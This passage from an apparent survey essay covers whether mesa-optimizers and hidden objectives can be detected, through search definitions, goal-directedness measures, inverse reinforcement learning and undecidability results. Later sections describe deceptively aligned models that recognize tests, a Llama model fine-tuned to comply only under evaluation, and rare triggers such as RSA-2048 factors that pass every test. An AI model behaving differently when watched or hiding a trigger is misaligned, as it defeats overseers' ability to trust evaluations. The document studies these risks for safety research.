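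Flint also describes retargetability, a property that may be more useful for detection. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase to a spot stored in its memory is retargetable, because changing a few memory cells sends the vase somewhere else. To make a ball settle in a different place, you would have to reshape the valley it rolls into. This test distinguishes a lookup table from a search program even if their outputs are identical. You could make the chess program play to lose by flipping the sign of its evaluation, but you would have to rewrite nearly every row of the table to get the same result. NicholasKees and janus likewise suggest looking for a part of the network that supplies a target to a more general search. But a network that only ever needed one target might have that target built in, so failing to retarget it wouldn't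 rule out a search.

### Planning without clean search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that networks probably don't search the way Monte Carlo tree search does, by repeatedly extending a tree of possible moves and keeping estimates of how good they are. An ordinary transformer can't send information back through the same layer within one forward pass. To evaluate ten positions one after another, it would need an evaluation mechanism at each of ten depths, and training would have to build each mechanism separately. Heuristics that skip most of the steps would use the network's capacity better. On this view, mesa-optimization also emerges gradually, with each generation of models doing a bit more of it.

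NicholasKees and janus argue that a learned search might also be hard to recognize because the candidates it considers may not look like solutions. Strong chess players remember groups of pieces as units, and can rule out many moves at once by noticing a threat that any good plan must deal with. Someone planning a long trip knows that they have to book a flight and get to the airport, almost regardless of the destination. A network that searched over threats or bottlenecks like these might never represent a complete plan. A researcher who trained a probe to find complete plans would get a negative result, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network wasn't searching.

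*Clarifying mesa-optimization* therefore proposes to ask about long-term planning, because a model that can't plan far ahead probably can't carry out a takeover, even if it clearly runs a search. Researchers would then be able to measure a matter of degree, such as how many steps ahead a model's predictions influence its choices, and track it from one model to the next. But planning ability is a measure of capability, and a model can plan far ahead for exactly the purpose its designers intended. The number of layers also matters less if a language model can reason in text, because it can propose a plan, criticize it and try another for as many steps as it has room for. Whether such a search is internal depends on whether the text counts as part of the system.

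The argument against clean search at least makes predictions. A network trained on small knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, should use heuristics rather than rediscover the standard step-by-step algorithm. A general language model should use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. A reader of the post expected the network to learn the standard knapsack algorithm if it had more layers than the weight limit, which would give it room for all the steps. Researchers can test this disagreement by training such networks and examining how they solve the problems.

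A later post, *searching for searching for search* (2024), concludes that the whole project is "conceptually fraught" and may not be worth pursuing. That seems too strong. The hard cases show that no sharp line separates optimizers from everything else, but the same is true of many useful categories. A network that simulated ten moves, scored each result and played the best one would clearly be an optimizer.

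### The lookup-table argument

Suppose that we settle on some version of the internal-search definition. Could we then tell whether a network is an optimizer by testing it thoroughly enough? There is a simple argument that we can't:

1. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it computes its outputs.
2. For any optimizer with a finite number of possible inputs, some lookup table gives the same output for every input.
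3. The table is not an optimizer, because it only retrieves stored answers.
4. A test that uses only outputs gives the same result for two systems whose outputs are always the same.
5. So no test of outputs alone can separate optimizers from non-optimizers in every case.

The conclusion follows from its premises. Someone who prefers Flint's or Yudkowsky's definition can reject the premise that being an optimizer is about how a system computes, but then they have changed the question. The table's existence is hard to dispute. A table can still exist for a system that has memory or acts at random, but it will be larger, because memory requires a row for every possible history of inputs and randomness requires probabilities in each row.

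A system produced by search doesn't necessarily search itself. Running a search may be the only practical way to fill in a table that plays good chess, so one can object that the table still involves search. But gradient descent also searched for a trained network's parameters, so we can't use this kind of history to determine whether the network does any searching of its own.

The argument rules out a test that works for every conceivable system, but not one that works for the systems people actually build, which are far too small to be complete lookup tables. Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs can work out about the behaviour of other programs, is a separate obstacle to a universal test.

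A 100-bit input, about a dozen characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or roughly 10³⁰, and a lookup table needs a row for each one. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if every answer were a single yes or no, the table would be nearly 10¹⁷ times too large for the network to hold. So if the network answers well on inputs that someone picks at random after training, it must have learned some regularity that generates the answers instead of storing them one by one.

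It's important that the tester picks the inputs afterwards, because a modern network could easily store a table of the answers to a million known test questions and use it to pass.

But a network can exploit a regularity without searching. A complete multiplication table for two 50-bit numbers, which also make up 100 bits of input, would have the same 10³⁰ rows. The method children learn in school needs only 2,500 single-digit products and some addition. It is short, always correct, and involves no comparison of alternatives. Good behaviour from a small network is therefore strong evidence of compression, but evidence of search only to the extent that the task has no short solution without search. For many tasks, nobody knows whether such a solution exists.

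### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

In 2019 Garrabrant asked the general version of this question, which is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the idea, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that people have a hunch about the answer but no exact statement to prove.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sets out what an exact statement might look like. Altair describes an agent as something with a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to select among those outcomes. This is close to a mesa-optimizer, with the representation of values serving as the mesa-objective. Altair uses the word "policy" for anything that may or may not have this structure.

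At each step, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action, and the environment then changes and produces the next observation. We can run every policy in a large class through every environment in another class for t steps, and keep only the policies that perform within ε of the ideal. Lookup tables can meet this standard, so we also discard every policy whose description is longer than ℓ. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with t, so the length limit excludes lookup tables when t is large.

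Let S(π) be the degree of agent structure in a policy π, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. The goal is to find a function f such that every surviving policy satisfies

S(π) ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ).

A function that is always 0 satisfies this but is useless. Altair hopes for one that approaches 1 as the runs get longer, the performance gets closer to ideal and the length limit gets tighter. The limit can't be tighter than the shortest description of a real agent, or nothing that performs well is left. With such a function, someone could calculate the least amount of agent structure a model must contain from its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. This would be valuable for detecting mesa-optimizers because it would need no access to the model's internals.

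Nobody has such a function. Altair says the proposal isn't yet a conjecture because most of its terms are undefined, including S, the most important one. The result also depends heavily on the environments. If they are all mazes without loops, the very short rule "keep to the left wall" always reaches the exit with no world model, planning or values. Only a varied class of environments could rule out policies like that. Some class of policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure at all, and Altair would find a proof of that just as exciting.

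### The world-model theorem

Altair suggests aiming for weaker results, such as a proof that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action does in each state. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state, takes a goal as part of its input, and responds without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is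 its failure rate.

A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. The theorem is that anyone who can query the agent with goals of their choice can construct an estimate whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and an agent that always matches the best possible policy, the error is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. With a failure rate of one half, the error at depth 51 rises only to 0.14. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

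The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.35. The agent succeeds if it presses a left button and the door then opens at most k times in 20 pulls, or if it presses a right button and the door then opens more than k times. For k = 6, the chance of success is about 42% for left and 58% for right, so a perfect agent presses right. For k = 7, the chances are about 60% and 40%, so it presses left. Someone who doesn't know the probability can try each k in turn, see that the agent switches between 6 and 7, and infer that the door opens on about 7 of every 20 pulls.

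The theorem depends mostly on the competence requirement. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it has to achieve in the next step, its behaviour can't be used to derive useful bounds on these probabilities. For imperfect agents, the theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed some of the other assumptions. The result still holds for agents that randomize their actions, as long as the failure rate is below one half. (At one half, an agent could answer every bet by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.) It also holds for agents that can't fully see the state they are in. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in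 proportion to (log n)/n.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states oddly requires the agent to somehow know how the hidden world works, even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After choosing the first button, the agent can act at random until it has made all the required attempts, so it only needs a good sense of which bet is likelier to pay off. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the hidden probabilities.

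So "contains a world model" here means only that someone else could reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's answers. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store those probabilities in one place or use them for planning. A lookup table with a row for every history and every goal could satisfy all the assumptions, and one could extract the same world model from it. Because the theorem holds for any architecture, we can't use it to determine which architecture an agent has.

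It also does not reveal a mesa-objective. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so the investigator has to supply the goal. In the maze with the red doors, an agent looking for doors and an agent looking for red things need the same map. If both can also follow instructions to go anywhere in the maze, the method recovers that map from each of them but does not show where either would go without instructions.

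## What can be inferred from behaviour alone

Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's model of the world from its choices because they set its goals. A suspected mesa-optimizer's goal is unknown, so it has to be inferred from the system's choices. A tester can measure how far the system behaves as if it had some goal, or try to work out which goal it has. A tester can also estimate how often the system fails, without considering its goals.

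### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much attributing goals improves the predictions.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation runs as follows:

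1. Choose a utility function, which is a score for each outcome. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average score that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its level of success.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better it does than a coin toss.

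For a single decision, each policy in step 2 chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. The best predictor of our mouse is the policy with β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½ and so goes to the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 80%.

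A prediction's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The best policy scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a coin toss scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the prediction becomes perfect as β grows, so its score rises to 0 and MEG is 0.69.

A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding the cheese so regularly is no more likely to be an accident than finding it. They note that one could add a minus sign to the score in such cases.

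They prove three properties of the measure:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged.
- MEG is never below zero, and never above the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A random policy scores zero. A policy that is the only optimal one, or the only worst one, reaches the maximum.
- MEG is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions can't affect.

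The first property is the reason for considering every value of β. If β were always 1, doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 would improve the prediction for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's preferences would not change. The second property means that longer problems can provide more evidence. Ten two-way choices, for example, allow a score of up to 6.9.

### When nobody knows the utility function

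For a suspected mesa-optimizer, nobody can carry out step 1. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define MEG for a whole class of utility functions as the highest score that any member gets. This is easy with the mouse because, after rescaling, it can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters to raise the score. This search can miss the highest score, so its result is only a lower bound.

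The investigator also has to choose which variables the utility function may depend on. If the function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards doing exactly what the policy does. This objective is trivial in the same way as the bottle cap's. A language model's actions are the text it outputs, so measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal very little.

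MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent has to get from the top left corner to a goal at the top right without stepping off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and applied the measure to the optimal policy for each size.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
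|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The second column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does. So the utility function with the highest MEG needn't be the one that produced the behaviour, even when the agent is perfect and the data are unlimited. (In the first row the search did worse than the true reward, which it could presumably have represented, so there it must have got stuck.)

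A policy's errors also greatly affect its MEG score. When the policy moved at random one step in ten, it scored only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best utility function found. MEG assumes that mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, and these random moves didn't follow that pattern.

Another of their theorems applies when a system's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. The system is then at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting, but a step towards a goal can look just like a goal. During training, a deceptively aligned model's behaviour therefore fits the hypothesis that its goal is to score well.

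### Cheese, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a series of objections using the same mouse. Some have quick answers. One worry is that any behaviour would count as seeking cheese if there is none in the grid, since wandering at random is then as good a way to get it as any other. A stone that can't move raises a similar worry. But neither the mouse nor the stone can affect whether it gets cheese, so MEG is zero by the third property.

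They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the answer in this case depends on how one sets up the model, since the mouse's moves might still lead to different states with the same utility. The reasoning behind the third property seems to cover this case too. If all policies get the same utility, the most random policy that gets it chooses each direction with equal probability. That policy predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, so MEG is again zero.

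Goals that differ only in detail are harder to tell apart. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a measure could in general distinguish a goal defined by a list of conditions from the same goal with one condition added. MEG can sometimes do this. In CliffWorld it gave the narrower goal a higher score, because the agent could have gone to the other goal squares and didn't. But if a mouse has only met one kind of cheese, "cheese" and "this kind of cheese" predict its behaviour equally well, as "doors" and "red things" do in a maze where only the doors are red. MacDermott and colleagues concede this limit, describing MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides and warning that it may be misleadingly low if the investigator fails to measure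 the variable the system's goal depends on.

The original paper is least useful for interacting agents. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to watch the other. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other does, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could fix the second mouse's policy and treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. That would be reasonable for a network playing against a fixed opponent, but not if the opponent adapts.

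Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such scores only describe how well a formal model fits a system. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because MacDermott and colleagues started from Dennett's view that goals are a matter of useful description. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measure because it makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidates. It also concedes that a high score shows only that behaviour is close to maximizing some function V, "not that a particular V is the agent's". This limitation matters most for a mesa-optimizer, because its mesa-objective is one particular function.

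Goals may also be hard to detect from a network's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard argue against proposals such as Xu and Rivera's classifiers, on the grounds that systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger networks, where researchers usually examine the activations as the network runs, but it shows that a difference in goals can be hard to find in the parameters.

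### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try its hardest to reach the cheese and succeed 80% of the time. MEG would be 0.19, the same as for a mouse that smells perfectly well and is often not interested. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort by comparing what a model achieves with what it is known to be capable of:

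goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full capability − random),

where each term is an average level of performance. In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know the heights, but can measure each block as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% each time. Suppose that picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and that the model's measuring skill, fully used, would give 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

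To find out how well each model could do if it made full use of its measuring skill, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated the towers that would result from errors of that size. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take several measurements. Of the models available in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its capability.

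This measure is in one way less useful than MEG for finding hidden objectives, because it covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A low score could come from another objective or from training that favoured short answers. A deceptively aligned model that put all its ability into the assigned task would get a perfect score.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of a goal that nobody had assigned. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move through grids to a goal square. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Where two paths were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

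In the experiment, the model sought keys that the task gave it no reason to collect. It may value having keys, which would be a strange goal, or it may only have learned that keys in mazes tend to be useful, which would be a mistaken belief. Both can produce the same moves, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Working back from actions to goals

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, and noted that the answer is usually not unique. For example, doubling all rewards does not change which policy is best. Behaviour also cannot rule out a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is optimal for that reward.

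How much ambiguity remains depends on what one assumes about the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out exactly for the standard assumptions. If the agent always acts optimally, its policy reveals which actions are best but usually not how it ranks the others. For example, if someone always orders the soup, we can't tell whether they prefer the fish or the salad. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If it picks better options more often, following the same known exponential formula as the mouse, its policy determines the ranking of all possible policies in that environment.

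This is a strong positive result, but it depends on the rule being right, and the ranking holds only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door half the time. One agent gets a reward of 1 for pulling the lever, and another gets 2 if the door opens. Pulling is worth 1 on average to both, and both prefer a button worth 1.5, so no amount of data on their behaviour under these conditions would tell them apart. If someone then oils the hinges and the door opens 90% of the time, pulling is still worth 1 to the first agent, which stays with the button, but 1.8 to the second, which switches to the lever.

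An observer who could freely design new environments would detect this difference. Under strong assumptions, such experiments can in principle identify a reward function. The agent must see everything relevant, maximize expected utility and generalize perfectly to each new environment. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Deceptive alignment adds another difficulty, because the model may adapt its behaviour to the experiment.

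### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we don't know how rational the agent is. They were thinking of people, who forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases. There are then two unknowns: the reward function, and the planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Consider an agent that always walks through the red door:

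- It picks the door with the highest reward, and red is worth 1 and blue 0.
- It picks the door with the lowest reward, and red is worth −1 and blue 0.

In any environment, a planner that maximises a reward function produces the same policy as one that minimises that function with its sign reversed. In fact, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore rewards and produce that policy regardless.

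Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which reward function an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Reversing the signs of both adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest. In one, the agent has no preferences and its planner just outputs the observed policy. In another, the agent is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. A short program can build either explanation from the policy alone, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function has to reproduce that policy.

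A realistic explanation, with specific preferences and biases, is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and state it only as a conjecture. Their theorem about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, though it does assume a programming language in which simple operations like reversing a sign are short. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about which preferences and mistakes are reasonable, as people do when they judge each other.

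The difference between the two descriptions matters when the planner changes, even if they agree about everything the agent would otherwise do. For example, Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It may behave exactly like a robot that simply wants clean floors until further training corrects its mistake.

The result also concerns only behaviour. A network's parameters contain more information than its policy, so someone who finds where a network stores its scores and how it compares them has evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. Part of the ambiguity then becomes harmless, because minimizing a score and maximizing its negative are the same search.

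### What a clean record is worth

A tester who can't discover a system's objective can still estimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose that n test situations are independent random draws from some distribution, and the system passes all of them. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If the failure rate were any higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tests give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million tests. Even that would allow up to a thousand failures a day in a system that handles a billion requests daily.

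The limit holds whatever is inside the system, whether it runs a search or looks up its answers in a table. But it assumes that the tests are independent and that graders catch every failure. If the graders notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. A thousand rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to a thousand. And if engineers retrain a system on the tests it failed and then run the same tests again, passing them all no longer justifies the limit.

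The limit applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes an imaginary agent that must cross a bridge over lava. Testers try it on 1,000 layouts, all with guardrails along the bridge. The agent takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut through the lava. It passes every test, so the formula puts its failure rate below 0.3%. In real use, only half the layouts have guardrails, so the agent takes the shortcut about half the time.

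A tester can allow for a limited change of this kind. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, so it is below about 3k/n. But layouts without guardrails never appeared in the tests, so no value of k is large enough here.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Even if a tester knows that an agent is competent and what it wants, they often can't infer what it would do in an untested situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for very favourable conditions. In the paper's basic setting, the observer knows the agent's utility function, the agent does whatever it expects to be best, and it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

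Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure varies. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The AI could hold either of two sets of beliefs about cause and effect, which fit the training data equally well. Under the first, A would help 20% of the new patients and B 80%. Under the second, A would help 80% and B 40%. The AI would prescribe B in the first case and A in the second, and nothing in its past behaviour shows which beliefs it has.

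Observers can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out a decision in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which is easier to meet when that situation was common in training. But they also prove that past behaviour rules out no decision if the agent learns only that something has changed, without learning how.

They also consider an agent that has internalized a proxy for the intended utility, which is the inner alignment problem. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the intended utility, behaviour again gives no information about what the agent would do. If the two are known to agree closely in training, behaviour gives some information. In the medical example, the observer can calculate a lower bound on how strongly the AI prefers B to A. The bound ranges from −1 to 1, and −1 means that the data give no information. With a known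 utility function, the bound is −0.4. With a proxy that indicates health at least 90% of the time when the intended measure does, it falls to −0.64. Neither bound is enough to rule out a decision, which would require a value above zero.

### When the system can recognize a test

In the lava example, the guardrails mislead the tester by accident, but a deceptively aligned model would look for such cues. Language models now often show signs of recognizing tests.

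Santos-Grueiro's theorem states that no statistical method can use test results to distinguish two policies that respond identically to everything that can happen in a test, including any cue that it is a test, but differ in some other situation. The two policies produce the same distribution of test results. This is the lookup-table argument applied to goals instead of structure. Running more tests of the same kind lowers the 3/n limit, but that limit still describes only behaviour under test. Santos-Grueiro also built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to comply fully when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when those signs were missing. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a policy, but not that training tends to produce one when it isn't designed to.

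A second result in the same paper suggests that making tests look more like real use restores some of their value. Suppose the model is equally likely to be in a test or in real use, and let I be the information it receives about which one it is in, measured with natural logarithms. The probability of any particular behaviour can then differ between the two by at most √(2I). If a cue lets the model guess correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and the difference can be at most 20 percentage points. A model that misbehaved whenever the cue pointed to real use would do so in 60% of real cases but also in 40% of tests, so the testers would catch it almost at once.

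However, I is an average over all situations, so a rare signal hardly affects it, even one that proves the model is not being tested. Suppose the model misbehaves when, and only when, it is given the factors of RSA-2048, and these turn up in one real case in a thousand and never in a test. The model then passes every test, even though I is only about 0.0003.

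## What undecidability and complexity theorems rule out

Tests that run a system can easily miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. Analysing the system's code might reveal the trigger, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits what such analysis can achieve.

Rice's theorem is about behavioural properties, which depend only on the outputs a program gives for each input. Examples are "always outputs the square of its input" and "never outputs the letter X". If some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, the property is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. An algorithm may still get many programs right, but every algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer for some programs.

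### The judge and the verifier

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) applies the theorem to AI. It assumes that we already have a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if it isn't. It also assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output and that at least one input has an unacceptable one. A program is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. A verifier would read the code of any program and the judge, and determine whether the program is aligned.

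The informal argument against such a verifier uses a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, which it can get, for example, by copying it from memory. The program then behaves so that the verifier is wrong. If the verifier outputs "aligned", the program gives an unacceptable output for some input. If the verifier outputs "misaligned", the program gives an acceptable output for every input. It can find each acceptable output by trying outputs until the judge approves one.

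The formal proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program A and input x, whether A eventually stops when it runs on x. A verifier would make this possible:

1. Take a program G that always gives acceptable outputs.
2. Write a new program T. Whatever its input, T first runs A on x, ignores the result, and then does what G would do.
3. If A halts on x, T behaves exactly like G and is aligned. If A runs forever, T never outputs anything and is not aligned.
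4. The verifier's verdict on T therefore reveals whether A halts on x.

The verifier only reads T's code, so nobody has to run T. The third step counts a program that never answers as misaligned. If we count such a program as aligned instead, the same argument works with a misaligned program in place of G and the verdicts reversed.

### What the proof leaves open

Melo and colleagues stress that this result applies to arbitrary programs. An ordinary feed-forward network, in which information passes through each layer once, performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, someone can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. This check requires limits on both running time and input length, because a program that always halts but accepts inputs of any length would have infinitely many inputs to check.

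The check quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. At a billion billion runs per second, checking every 80-bit input (about ten characters of text) would take two weeks, and checking every 100-bit input would take 40,000 years.

Another option is to build a system from components that have the property, combined in ways that preserve it. The simplest example is a filter that applies the judge to every output and replaces any rejected output with an approved one. The filtered system is aligned whatever the network inside it does, provided the network halts. The main difficulty is then writing the judge. The filter also removes the need to detect whether the network contains an optimizer.

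Agents are harder because they call a model in a loop that may never end. A fixed limit on the number of steps solves this. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., 2025), also suggests giving the system a utility function R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward for reaching a state and C is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. Unlike a step limit, which works on any system, this only works if the system maximizes that utility function. A mesa-optimizer may have a different objective, in which case the growing cost gives it no reason to stop.

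One objection to the whole argument is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so if it is still running after 2^M steps without new input, it has repeated a state and will never halt. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need checking. But the check mostly needs extra time, since simulating the computer and counting its steps takes only a little more than 2M bits of memory. That is still more than the computer has, so it can't run this check on itself as the informal argument requires.

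### From behaviour to structure

Melo and colleagues call their question "the inner alignment problem" and cite mesa-optimizers as one reason a model might behave well in training and badly later. But the theorem doesn't show that mesa-optimizers are undetectable. Rice's theorem covers only properties that two programs with identical behaviour must share. Being an optimizer is instead a structural property, which the chess program from earlier has and the lookup table of its moves lacks. The judge also detects bad outputs of any kind, whether or not a mesa-optimizer causes them.

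However, structural properties can be undecidable too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes them as decidable and gives the example of having at most 100 states. That is true of properties readable directly from the code, but not of all properties that depend on what happens when the code runs. For example, the question "does this AI ever reach a certain internal state?" is undecidable for programs in general. Melo and colleagues list it among the behavioural questions, but it is structural, since two programs with the same outputs can pass through different states.

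The same is true of whether a program ever searches. Given any program A, we can write a program T that takes a whole number n and outputs its square root, rounded down. T first runs A for n steps. If A hasn't halted by then, T calculates the root digit by digit. If A has halted, T tries every whole number up to n and picks the largest one whose square is no more than n. Both methods give the same answer, so we know all of T's outputs in advance, and we know that T always halts. But T searches on some input if and only if A eventually halts. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program ever searches would therefore solve the halting problem.

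This argument works only if n can be as large as we like. If n is at most a million, we can run T on every n and see which method it uses.

A trained network is like the limited version of T. It has a fixed number of parameters, stores each with finite precision, and accepts inputs up to some maximum length. There are only finitely many networks of a given size, so for any precisely defined property there is a finite table with the correct answer for each of them. An algorithm can look up answers in that table, so the property is decidable. The table's existence doesn't give us a way to fill it in. But if the definition refers only to the network's parameters and activations, we could in principle run the network on every possible input, record all the activations, and check whether they meet the definition. This would take far too long for any useful network.

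We lack a precise definition of an optimizer. For example, we could call a network an optimizer if we can read a score for each available action from its activations and it always takes the action with the highest score, but this doesn't specify how we may read the scores. If we allow any procedure, every network qualifies, because the procedure could give the top score to whichever action the network is about to take. If a score has to be a weighted sum of activations, the definition excludes networks that search but store their scores in some other form. Once we choose a rule for reading scores, the check is finite, but neither a theorem nor a faster computer can determine which rule captures what people are worried about.

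### One system or every system

Gumbau Mezquita argues that verification remains undecidable even for finite systems. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that, roughly, no algorithm can determine whether any given logical statement holds in all finite structures.

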